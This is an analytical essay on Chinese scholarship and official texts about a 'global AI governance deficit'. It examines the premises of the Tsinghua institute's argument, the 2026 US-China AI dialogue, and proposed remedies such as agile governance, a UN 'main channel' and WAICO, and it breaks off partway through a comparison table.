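# The Global AI Governance Deficit: A Claim in Chinese Policy Scholarship

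## What "governance deficit" means and where the phrase comes from

Chinese scholars and officials argue that artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing faster than scattered international institutions can govern it, and that the gap is widening. Some of them call this gap a "governance deficit" (治理赤字, *zhili chizi*), meaning the difference between the governance a problem needs and the governance that exists or works. Governance here means whatever states, companies and other bodies use to manage a problem that crosses borders, including treaties, technical standards, inspections, voluntary pledges and standing forums.

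The fullest scholarly version of the argument comes from the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its dean, Xue Lan, is a scholar of public policy. According to the Internet Governance Forum's biographical page, *Mr. Lan Xue*, he heads China's national expert committee on AI governance and sits on the UN Committee of Experts on Public Administration and the forum's own leadership panel. In May 2026, he joined a discussion of advanced AI convened by US senator Bernie Sanders on Capitol Hill, according to the introduction to *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), an English translation of one of his talks. The institute also works with industry, and it produced *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, a consultation draft on China's approach to governing AI, jointly with Alibaba. Xue's posts put him close to Chinese policy, but his papers are not government statements.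 I-AIIG authors mostly write of a "gap", a "time lag" and "fragmentation", while "deficit" is more common in official language and among other Chinese scholars.

### The phrase in Chinese official texts

China's president, Xi Jinping, spoke of a governance deficit in 2017 at a forum on the Belt and Road Initiative, his programme of infrastructure and trade links. In *President Xi's speech at opening of Belt and Road forum*, Xi (2017) told the delegates that "Deficit in peace, development and governance poses a daunting challenge to mankind". He was not talking about AI, which he mentioned much later in the speech, beside nanotechnology and quantum computing, as a field in which the participating countries should cooperate.

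Two years later in Paris, Xi listed four deficits, adding trust and putting governance first. The Chinese text, *为建设更加美好的地球家园贡献智慧和力量* (Xi, 2019), uses the phrase 破解治理赤字, roughly "crack the governance deficit", while the English text, China Daily's *Endeavor to Shape the Future of Humanity* (2019), uses the milder "address". Under this heading Xi included climate change, cybersecurity, the refugee crisis, protectionism and attacks on multilateral bodies. The passage does not mention AI, and cybersecurity is the closest topic it covers. Xi proposed that all countries make rules through consultation, with the United Nations at the centre.

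China's first global proposal devoted to AI, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议* (Global AI Governance Initiative), followed in 2023. Its opening paragraphs describe AI's risks as hard to foresee and AI governance as a task common to every country. They call for open, fair and effective governance mechanisms but do not use the word "deficit".

The word returned in September 2025 with the Global Governance Initiative (GGI), Xi's proposal for reforming international institutions in general. The *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says, "The deficit in global governance continues to grow", and lists three deficiencies in existing institutions: the Global South has too few seats, states flout the UN Charter and Security Council resolutions, and the institutions deliver too little. AI appears under the third, though the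 term used there is "gaps" ("Governance gaps exist in new frontiers"). The paper also lists AI with international finance, cyberspace, climate change, trade and outer space as areas "where governance is in urgent need and scant supply". This describes a deficit without using the word, and none of the other official texts comes closer to applying the idea to AI.

The most recent official statement is a June 2026 white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, from China's State Council Information Office (2026). The English text describes deficits of peace, development, security, trust and health, as well as a democratic deficit in global finance, and presents the GGI as the response to "a widening governance deficit". But for AI it again refers to "governance gaps", and to an "AI divide" between countries. It also lists among the country's contributions China's proposal for a World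 Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body established in Shanghai in July 2026.

In these texts, Beijing's position is that the world has a governance deficit and that AI has governance gaps. The two words tend to refer to different problems. The white paper links the general deficit to "growing efforts to undermine the United Nations", which is damage to an existing institution, and uses "gaps" for areas where nobody has written rules yet. The choice of noun may be no more than a drafter's habit, so it would be a mistake to read too much into it.

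### The United Nations' sentence

The plainest official statement that AI has a governance deficit is in the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). Paragraph v of its executive summary begins, "There is, today, a global governance deficit with respect to AI." The Secretary-General had set up this body of outside experts in October 2023. Its interim report that December, also titled *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), included a chapter called "The Global Governance Deficit".

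The final report also explains the phrase. Norms and institutions for AI are new, fragmented and incomplete, often nobody is accountable for systems that affect other people, and compliance is mostly voluntary. The members identified gaps in representation, coordination and implementation. On representation, they found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of the seven initiatives they sampled. They also counted hundreds of guides, frameworks and sets of principles, but found none that was both global in reach and comprehensive in coverage.

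Two of the members were Chinese: Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, a former Spanish state secretary, and James Manyika of Google. All served in a personal capacity, and the text records a majority consensus, so no member had to agree with every point. It would therefore be wrong to read the sentence as either Chinese language inserted into a UN document or a Western diagnosis that China merely repeats.

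The official Chinese version of the UN AI Advisory Body's 2024 report, *治理人工智能，助力造福人类*, supports the same reading. It translates "deficit" in that sentence as 缺陷, a defect or flaw, rather than Xi's 赤字. In English, political scientists were already complaining of a "democratic deficit" in European institutions decades before Xi's speech.

### A definition, and two kinds of deficit

Definitions of the term come from scholars, and the most exact is in Cai and Li (2024), *全球数字治理赤字*, a study of the deficit in global digital governance, of which AI is one part. Cai Cuihong is a professor at Fudan University's Center for American Studies in Shanghai, and Li Yuhua was then a master's student at the same university. They begin from Xi's 2017 speech and then explain the metaphor, citing a 2017 article in the Communist Party journal *Red Flag Manuscript*. Just as a deficit in public finance means spending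 more than one takes in, a deficit in global governance means that global problems multiply while the system, its rules and its capacity cannot respond effectively.

One can write the governance deficit as D = N − G, where N is the governance a problem requires and G is the governance that functions. The deficit can widen because N rises faster than G, as when a powerful technology spreads, or because G falls, as when a state leaves a treaty. The white paper attributes the general deficit largely to falling G, whereas the argument about AI is mostly about rising N, and G may be growing too. The budget metaphor is weaker on measurement, because a finance ministry can count revenue and spending in the same currency, but N and G have no unit. People who disagree about what governance a technology needs will also disagree about whether there is a deficit.

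Cai and Li divide the deficit in two. A *supply deficit* is a lack of the things governance rests on, and they include bad distribution and competing supply as well as plain absence. They look for it in three places:

- **Material foundations.** At the end of 2022 about 66% of the world's people used the internet, but only 40% in Africa. Between 2015 and 2022 the bandwidth gap between users in the least developed countries and the world average grew from 45 to 195 kilobits per second.
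- **Institutions.** No international organisation has digital governance as its sole business, most of the rules are non-binding "soft law", and rival regional trade agreements pull countries apart.
- **Ideas.** The dominant ideas, in their view, are out of date. They name two: that a hegemonic power should run the system, and that governments should keep out of cyberspace.

An *effect deficit* is governance that works badly in practice. Cai and Li attribute it partly to missing foundations and partly to the conduct of the parties. This half of their scheme is much less neutral than its name. They list three effects, "digital hegemonism", "digital protectionism" and "digital imperialism", and their description of each implicates the United States or its companies. Their leading example of hegemonism is the October 2022 American ban on selling advanced chips to China. The ban's defenders would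 call it a way of governing a dangerous technology, so it counts as a deficit only if one already considers it illegitimate. Cai and Li see digital barriers raised by the United States and its allies as disguised containment, but those raised by developing countries as mostly self-defence.

The supply half, apart from its remarks on hegemonic ideas, is easier to use without taking sides, because a reader can accept that binding rules are scarce and internet access is unequal while rejecting everything in the list of effects. Other Chinese authors apply the word "deficit" directly to AI. In *三大全球倡议与人工智能全球治理的新理路*, for example, Zhang (2024) finds deficits of development, security and civilisation.

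### Lag, fragmentation and the AI divide

Writers often conflate "deficit" with three other terms that appear beside it. Cai and Li include the digital divide and fragmentation in the supply deficit and treat the speed of technology as one of its causes. *Global AI Governance*, an abstract from another Fudan centre, lists fragmented rules, concentrated technology and unequal governing capacity separately. Separating them is safer because each of these conditions can occur without the others.

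A governance deficit can arise without new technology. The World Trade Organization has one rulebook and one system for settling disputes, and its members agreed to both. But since December 2019 that system has been unable to hear appeals, because the United States blocked the appointment of judges. The white paper complains of this paralysis without naming the United States. The WTO lacks a working court, and this problem does not stem from technology outpacing the law, rival tribunals or computing power.

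The *pacing problem* (步调不一致) is that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it. The early motor car, which Xue discusses in his talk, is a good example. For a decade or two after Karl Benz built his prototype, cars had no suitable roads, driving licences or traffic lights. This lag did not create a global shortfall, because cars were then a novelty for the rich and each country could supply what was missing by itself, as the United States began to do with its highways in 1916. Xue told the story to argue that society shapes technology as much as the reverse, but he also described a similar lag in AI, which he said is developing at "a breathtaking pace" while the social systems around it develop much more slowly. Chinese scholars' usual answer to the pacing problem is *agile governance* (敏捷治理), which means regulating early with imperfect rules, revising them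 often, and working with companies before punishing them.

*Fragmentation* means that many bodies and rules cover the same issue without coordination, and sometimes conflict. Digital trade is a fairly pure example. An agreement on data flows may serve the two countries that signed it well, but a company that sells in five such zones faces five sets of rules, some of them incompatible. This can happen even when there are plenty of rules, the technology hasn't changed for years, and all the countries are equally advanced. Cai and Li would still count this as a deficit, since they want a single global regime and the regional deals make one harder to reach. A related term, *regime complex* (机制复合体), describes a set of overlapping institutions on one issue, none of which ranks above the others. The term is neutral, and a regime complex is fragmented only if its institutions coordinate badly.

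The *AI divide* (智能鸿沟, also "intelligence divide") is the gap between countries in their ability to build, use and shape AI. The UN AI Advisory Body reported in 2024 that developing countries hosted none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing centres able to train large models. In a footnote, the body calls the figure a proxy, because most such centres lack the graphics processors that advanced AI uses. The body presumably did not count China as a developing country, although China's own diplomats do.

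Nuclear power shows how such a divide can exist under strong governance. According to the UN AI Advisory Body, 182 states have signed comprehensive safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects them and in return helps them use nuclear technology peacefully. Most of those states still cannot build a reactor. Likewise, even if every country signed and obeyed an AI treaty, a country without chips or engineers would still be unable to train a large model.

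The technology divide can still add to the governance deficit. Countries with little technology have little say in the rules, which Cai and Li call a deficit of participation, and they have less obligation to follow rules made without them.

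## The argument for a global AI governance deficit, premise by premise

I-AIIG's scholars have made this argument to several audiences since 2024, and never in quite the same form. They do not number its steps, but it comes down to this:

1. AI changes faster than the rules meant to govern it.
2. Many international bodies deal with AI, but they coordinate badly and most of what they produce binds nobody.
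3. Rivalry between the leading AI states stops them from repairing this.
4. **Thus:** the gap between AI and its governance widens.

### How the argument changed between 2024 and 2026

In March 2024 Xue spoke at the China Development Forum, a conference hosted by a research centre of China's State Council. According to the China Development Research Foundation's summary of the session (2024), he named five challenges. First, AI moves quickly, while every law has to go through rounds of argument and consultation. Second, companies do not know what worries the government and officials do not know what the technology might do, so at times the two sides share a "common ignorance" (共同无知). Third, misusing AI takes few resources, while guarding against misuse takes many. Fourth, the organisations seeking a role in governing AI form a regime complex, and they sometimes contradict one another. Fifth,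 China and the United States are competing fiercely over technology. Only the last two challenges are about international governance, since a single government acting alone would still face the first three.

The fullest diagnosis is the Institute for AI International Governance's *Stride Toward the Measurable AI Governance* (2025), from November of that year. The institute describes a "superficial prosperity" of summits and declarations with little effect, and says outright that the gap between AI and its governance is widening, which Xue's five challenges had not included. It traces the gap to four "structural contradictions":

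- AI is a moving target, while governance depends on stable knowledge.
- Policymakers treat development and governance as opposites, so that strong rules seem to mean weak innovation.
- The logic of national competition suppresses the logic of cooperation.
- The tools of governance are too crude for the problem.

This list no longer includes the asymmetries of information and cost, and fragmentation now appears as one symptom of poor tools. The point about policymakers' beliefs is new and falls outside the three premises. It may be the most hopeful item on the list, since changing a belief is easier than ending a rivalry.

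Xue gave a more political version in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, in a conversation with Tang Shiqi of Peking University and Song Guoyou of Fudan. A translation appears in Tracking People's Daily's *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*. The conversation must date from after September 2025, because Xue refers to the GGI. He describes a "time lag" (时间差) that keeps governance always behind technology, and a "maze of rules" (规则迷宫) that countries have to navigate. He adds that governments disagree about what the risks are and where to draw red lines, and that the leading AI states are "competitors", not "cooperators". In his view, climate diplomacy went better because countries reached consensus on it while relations were good.

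On 30 April 2026 Senator Sanders asked Xue whether the world had come together to address the threat from AI. Xue said that it had tried, but that its efforts were fragmented and less effective than they should be. According to the transcript in the Institute for AI International Governance's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), he gave three reasons: the risks are uncertain, the technology outpaces governance, and geopolitics keeps the major AI countries apart. In 2024 he had listed fragmentation as one of his causes, but here he was explaining why it exists.

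Xiao Qian, I-AIIG's vice dean, shifted the emphasis again that July. Xiao (2026), in *China's vision for global AI governance*, opens by contrasting accelerating AI with fragmented governance, but then lists the problems as the AI divide, barriers to data and computing power, and incompatible national rules, without listing speed separately. Xue returned to speed at the end of the month, telling People's Daily that earlier technologies had given societies decades or even a century to adapt, and that a new one can now arrive "like a tsunami". Pekingnology (2026) carries that interview in English.

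Speed and rivalry appear in some form throughout, while fragmentation's role varies. Over two years, the argument has also shifted from regulatory problems towards diplomatic ones.

### Speed, and the missing standard

Xue attributes the lag mostly to procedure. He argues that legislatures move more slowly than developers because they have to be careful, while developers do not. He pointed out in July 2026 that large models had been around for only two or three years.

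But all law lags. Xue told Sanders that regulation and policy are "always slower than the technology". If that is so, a lag is normal, and calling it a deficit requires a standard for how much lag is too much. I-AIIG has no such standard. It concedes that global governance lacks a common "yardstick", and the one it proposes to build would score countries on how well they balance development with governance. Such an index could show that one country's rules trail its industry by more than another's, but not how large a lag is dangerous.

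I think there is a decent reply, although I-AIIG does not spell it out. A lag matters when serious, irreversible harm can occur before a rule is in place. Early cars killed people, but in separate accidents, and towns could still put up traffic lights a year later to prevent more deaths. Xue sorts AI's risks into misuse, loss of control, and wider effects on society, and calls loss of control the most worrying. A rule made after control is lost may be useless. A year or two of lag in regulating fake videos is unpleasant but probably bearable. So the premise holds for some risks but not others, which is a weaker claim than I-AIIG makes.

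The lag also varies. China's interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023, about nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Xue cited them to Sanders as an example of adaptive governance. Governments can evidently act quickly when they want to, but agreements between them take years.

Some of what I-AIIG records for 2025 is politicians moving to reduce existing rules, rather than rules lagging behind AI. The institute's report lists the Trump administration's repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI and the European Union's "Digital Omnibus", a proposal to lighten duties under its AI Act. The speed of AI cannot explain these decisions, but competition might.

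### Many bodies, few binding rules

The claim that international bodies are many but weak bundles several claims together, and the evidence for them varies.

I-AIIG is persuasive on bindingness, which it assesses forum by forum. The UN General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, but both are "largely advisory" and depend on the goodwill of member states. The G7 is building a network for standards among rich countries, while the G20 rarely goes beyond stating principles. The BRICS group, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the African Union concentrate on building capacity and are short of money. The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 have produced voluntary pledges, and the Paris summit of February 2025 weakened the safety agenda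 of the earlier summits. I-AIIG leaves out one important agreement, the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024 and binds the states that ratify it. A single treaty with limited membership does not change the general picture, but it does make "mostly non-binding" a more accurate description than "non-binding".

Few dispute that many bodies govern AI. Geith and colleagues (2025) coded more than a hundred such institutions. Their number alone does not show that they interfere with one another.

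The usual evidence on participation is the UN advisory body's table of seven initiatives outside the UN: the AI principles of the OECD (whose members are mostly rich economies) and of the G20, the drafting group for the Council of Europe treaty, declarations from the Global Partnership on AI and the G7, and the statements from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Only the G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) took part in all seven. The 118 countries that took part in none include 48 of 54 in Africa, 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. All 29 countries in the Western group took part in at least one.

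These figures are striking, but they measure exclusion, which is a different complaint from fragmentation. A country in all seven initiatives may well find them confusing to navigate, while a country in none has no part in them. The table also omits UN instruments by design, including the 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which all 193 UNESCO member states adopted. It stops in 2024, before the UN dialogue and WAICO existed.

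The "maze of rules" argument has a further weakness. Xue says that overlapping mechanisms make rules costly to carry out, but a government can ignore a non-binding declaration without penalty. Compliance costs come mainly from national laws, which are binding and which companies must satisfy country by country. Xiao writes more cautiously that differing national approaches "could" produce conflicting standards and duplicated burdens, which leaves open whether they have done so yet. I-AIIG's November report gives no example of two international AI rules that a state cannot obey at the same time.

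Even if the bodies are fragmented, it does not follow that this is bad. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compared AI with older international regimes and found arguments for and against centralisation. A central body has more political weight and saves states the expense of attending many forums. It also tends to be slow and brittle, and it faces a dilemma between breadth and depth, because strict rules deter members and a large membership weakens the rules. Having several forums lets governments leave one that is stuck. For example, states that had failed to secure a ban on anti-personnel landmines in the UN's conventional weapons talks signed their own treaty at Ottawa in 1997.

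If AI does develop faster than rules can, a single large institution that takes years to amend anything is poorly suited to governing it. So the premise about speed counts to some extent against the complaint about fragmentation.

I-AIIG's best reply is in the same paper. Cihon, Maas and Kemp expected fragmentation to persist, without calling it good, and advised watching whether the scattered bodies organise themselves or prove inadequate. Five years later, I-AIIG in effect judges them inadequate, and the Paris summit supports that judgement. The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, which account for two of the seven initiatives in the UN table, merged their work in 2024. That is some evidence against I-AIIG's view, but one merger is weak evidence of a trend.

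### Rivalry, and what the US-China talks have produced

Hostility between rivals does not by itself rule out agreement on rules. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. The question here is how hostility has affected AI governance.

The US and China held their first official talks on AI in May 2024. Geopolitechs, in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, describes the meeting as mostly "setting up the table". That November, Xi and Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Direct talks on AI safety then stopped for about two years. In May 2026, Donald Trump visited Beijing and the two presidents agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as China's foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental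 dialogue on AI* (2026). AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue* expected this agreement to end the freeze. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

The first session took place in September during the eighth round of trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two sides announced a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets their statements side by side. They match almost word for word, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.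 The Americans promised another exchange "by" November, while the Chinese promised one "in" November.

The details were left for the November talks. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary that draws on people close to the negotiations, says there was too little time to settle them in September. The two sides still had to define a major risk, agree which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to report, and find a way for other countries to be heard. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent added another item a week before the presidents met again, an exchange of methods for testing models before release. But on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would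 follow an alert.

The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. If Beijing confirms Bessent's version, the agreement would extend the 2024 nuclear understanding to military action more broadly, but otherwise his version is one side's description of a conversation. A caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still listed the dialogue's November round as scheduled for that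 month.

Six months of diplomacy have produced one session within a trade negotiation, a warning channel with no published rules, and a military understanding that only Washington has described. These results are limited, but they are more than Xue seems to have expected in July, when he saw "little reason to expect more" from the United States. The two countries achieved them despite continuing rivalry. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Rivalry has not *stopped* the leading states from cooperating, so the premise as I-AIIG's scholars tend to put it is too strong.

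A weaker version of the premise is still plausible, which is that rivalry seems to limit cooperation to what Washington and Beijing can settle between themselves without binding anyone. At the same Shenzhen summit, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). None of this has improved coordination among the many existing bodies, which is the subject of the fragmentation premise, and the dialogue adds another forum, with two members.

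### From a gap to a widening gap

The deficit D = N − G widens only if the governance that AI needs (N) grows faster than the governance that functions (G). The premise about speed compares the pace of AI with the pace of rules, which is not quite the same. A technology can change quickly without needing much more governance each year if few people use it or it does little harm.

I-AIIG addresses this omission with what it calls "deep embedding". It argues that AI has moved into autonomous agents, robots, cars, and the routine operations of companies and governments, so each advance now affects more people than the last. That seems right, and it makes a rising N believable. Claims about G are harder to support. The institute grants that 2025 brought unprecedented governance activity but says that most of it was ineffective. That may well be true, but the institute has no measure of effectiveness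 for 2025, or for 2023 as a comparison. G also moves in jumps, since a treaty can sit in draft for a decade and then close much of a gap in a year. The texts give good grounds for believing that the gap is wide, but the claim that it is widening is a judgment by informed people, who may be right.

### An illustration: one open-weight model in three countries

In an invented case, a Chinese company publishes the weights of a language model, the numbers that make it work, so that anybody can download, run and alter it. An American platform hosts the files. A clinic in Ethiopia, a country in none of the seven initiatives in the UN table, downloads them, retrains the model on its own records, and uses it to advise patients in Amharic. This use is realistic enough, because the journalist who interviewed Xue in July had met an Ethiopian delegate who valued Chinese AI for supporting Amharic. After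 some months, the model begins to recommend dangerous doses of a common drug.

**The developer.** China's interim measures apply to generative AI services offered to the public inside China, so they cover the company's own chatbot at home but not the copy in Addis Ababa. The company may also have signed the safety commitments that leading Chinese firms adopted in 2025, but those are voluntary. Speed explains part of this gap, since officials wrote the measures for online services rather than for files that anyone can copy. Rivalry may explain another part, because a government competing for users abroad has little reason to restrict its own companies. The rest is an ordinary limit of law, since most countries' laws stop at the border.

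The platform hosting the weights has its own terms of use and must obey general American law on illegal material. None of the seven initiatives puts an enforceable duty on a platform to test the weights it stores. No international body has written a rule on this, so "fragmentation", which implies rules that overlap or conflict, is the wrong word for the gap.

Ethiopian law on medicine and personal data applies to the clinic using the model, as it would to any other clinic. But the clinic probably has nobody who can test a retrained model before patients rely on it. The three premises don't account for this problem, which is part of the AI divide that Xiao listed first. Ethiopia does take part in forums that work on AI capacity, since it belongs to BRICS and hosts the headquarters of the African Union, but according to I-AIIG both lack funds. Membership in all seven initiatives would have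 changed little for the clinic, because none of them tests models for its members.

Finally, suppose the developer discovers the fault and tells the Chinese government. The US government will hear about it if the new channel works and the two governments decide that bad medical advice counts as a serious incident. But neither government has published anything that obliges it to tell the Ethiopian government.

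## The proposed remedies and whether they follow from the diagnosis

Chinese scholars and officials propose five main remedies. Agile governance addresses the premise about speed, and making the United Nations the "main channel" (主渠道) addresses the one about fragmentation. Measurable governance, I-AIIG's own idea, would supply the missing yardstick. Capacity building addresses the AI divide, which the three premises leave out. Officials present WAICO, the new organisation in Shanghai, as a way to turn principles into action.

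The proposed remedy for rivalry between states is the least developed. The Institute for AI International Governance recommends that competing states look for areas of shared interest, or "anchors", such as AI safety and basic science, and hold regular talks about them. The US-China dialogue of 2026 roughly matches this recommendation.

### Agile governance, at home and between states

Xue explained agile governance in Kuo's *Agile Governance*, a podcast interview recorded in Dalian in 2026. His first rule is that regulators should change their mindset, moving fast and accepting that a rule will have gaps, because AI will have changed by the time they finish a comprehensive one. The second is that regulators and companies should stop treating each other as enemies. The third is that regulators should prefer light-touch tools.

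China's rules on generative AI are an example of this method. The April 2023 draft gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. The final version, published that July, dropped the deadline and exempted systems that a company does not offer to the public. Regulators labelled the measures "interim" and had already issued separate rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so they can replace one set of rules without revising the others.

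Companies in this partnership negotiate with Chinese regulators knowing that they may be punished if the talks go badly. Kuo also raised the crackdown on technology companies with Xue. During that crackdown, in 2021, China's competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan.

All of Xue's rules are difficult to apply between states. China's internet regulator can rewrite its own measures, but changing a treaty usually requires the consent of each party. There are exceptions, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, whose members can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers through a vote that binds all of them, without a new round of ratification. But those members had agreed to count tonnes of listed chemicals, and AI has no equivalent measure yet.

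Partnership and light tools are even harder to transfer to the global level. An international body that cannot fine anyone uses light tools because it has no heavy ones. Agile governance at that level would probably consist of non-binding texts that diplomats revise often, and I-AIIG already complains that there are too many non-binding texts.

The method makes more sense when many governments use it separately. I-AIIG's first recommendation fits this approach. It combines regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator watches a new product in controlled real-world trials, with technical standards that engineers write while a technology is still in development. A country can run a sandbox by itself, and international standards bodies already exist. But if thirty countries revise their rules every year, those rules may diverge further, which would make fragmentation worse.

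### The United Nations as "main channel"

China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative backed discussions, within the UN framework, on setting up an international institution to govern AI. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 called the UN the main channel. In *以联合国为"主渠道"的全球人工智能治理进程*, Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji (2026) of Fudan University say that, as the main channel, the UN would connect existing mechanisms, bring their norms into line and protect the public interest. Other bodies would cooperate with the UN, which would not have exclusive control.

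Making the UN the main channel for AI governance does follow from a diagnosis of fragmentation, and this is partly happening. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations used UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics as a reference for its own guide, and Colombia's Constitutional Court cited the recommendation when it ruled on judges' use of generative AI. A main channel would also include the 118 countries outside the seven initiatives, since nearly all states belong to the UN.

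But the UN is itself rather fragmented. In July 2025 its agencies reported 729 AI projects across 53 entities, 79% more projects than a year earlier. Jiang and Jiang complain that mandates overlap, that the UN has no dedicated AI department, and that agencies may compete with each other. They add that deciding by consensus pushes sensitive subjects off the agenda.

The UN's two newest AI bodies are promising but limited. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses risks, opportunities and effects, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets governments and others discuss policy. Neither covers military AI. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. There the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, asked the UN to bring coherence to a "fragmented global AI governance landscape". The South Centre's *Statement to the First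 Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) also called for "interoperability, not uniformity", so that national rules would work together without becoming identical, and for results that are funded and audited.

Xue had made a similar case for interoperability at a preparatory consultation, where he called the Dialogue "timely and important", according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Professor Xue Lan Addresses UN Global Dialogue Consultation on AI Governance* (2026). His institute had been more skeptical in November 2025, when it predicted that two advisory bodies without decision-making power or strong enforcement would have limited influence. A two-day meeting could not change that, because the General Assembly sets their mandates. Advisory bodies can still matter, however. The UN's climate panel cannot give governments orders, but its reports gave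 climate negotiators a shared set of facts.

### What an index could measure

I-AIIG's fourth recommendation is a country index meant to expose imbalances, such as "strong technology, weak regulation" in one country or advanced governance but too little innovation in another. I-AIIG hopes that shared figures would reduce misjudgements between governments, draw money towards neglected work such as safety research, and help regulators find where their rules conflict.

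Some of this is feasible, since an index could record whether a country requires safety tests before release, how many inspectors it employs, or whether it recognises another country's certificates. But these measures describe individual countries, while the claimed deficit is global. Every country's score could rise while nobody took responsibility for a model that crosses borders, as in the Ethiopian clinic example.

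An index also can't settle what counts as good governance, because its designers have to decide that first. They could score American controls on chip exports positively as a safeguard or negatively as an obstacle to development. I-AIIG wants objective benchmarks to get past competing narratives, but rival benchmarks have begun to appear. In July 2026 Fudan University released its own Global AI Governance Index, which takes the perspective of the Global South.

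Governments that care about a ranking will try to influence it. The World Bank abandoned its *Doing Business* index in 2021 after investigators found that staff, under pressure from the bank's leadership, had altered data in a way that improved China's position in one edition. An AI index would need protection against similar pressure from every large state, but I-AIIG's proposal describes no such protection.

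### Capacity building

China has put more practical effort into capacity building than into any of the other remedies except WAICO. It led a General Assembly resolution on it in July 2024, and set up a group of friendly states at the UN with Zambia to promote the work. By the time Jiang and Jiang wrote, China and the UN had held three training workshops. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with six regional and multilateral groupings, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

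The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, has more than 130 members, so five thousand places come to about seven or eight per member each year. That could make a real difference to a small ministry where nobody understands AI, but it will not give a country an AI industry.

How much this training improves governance depends on what it teaches. Teaching people to deploy AI narrows the AI divide but does not necessarily help anyone control the technology, and wider use may even increase a country's need for governance. The South Centre asked specifically for the ability to "test, evaluate and verify AI systems", which the Ethiopian clinic lacked.

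### WAICO, from proposal to treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where China also issued the thirteen-point Action Plan. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that Xi took up the proposal that November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea. By June 2026, the government had sped up preparations for WAICO, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

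On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes AI cooperation and global AI governance. Eight more states, among them Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, making China the first member to ratify. Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman put the number of founding members at 38 and said China was still working to bring the organisation into operation, Xinhua reported.

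The most systematic study of WAICO appeared just before the signing. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared fifteen AI governance instruments and institutions. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua, which is also I-AIIG's university, and the fifth is in Rio de Janeiro. They read each body's public documents and gave it 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of several principles. Five of these make up an index:

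orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

They also scored breadth of membership from 0 (a club) to 1 (open to every state), and formalisation from 0 to 5, according to how many of five features a body has: a published charter, a permanent secretariat, its own budget, rules for voting and a clear list of members. These are some of their results:

| Instrument or institution | Orientation | Breadth | Formalisation |
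|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO (as proposed) | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| China's 2023 initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
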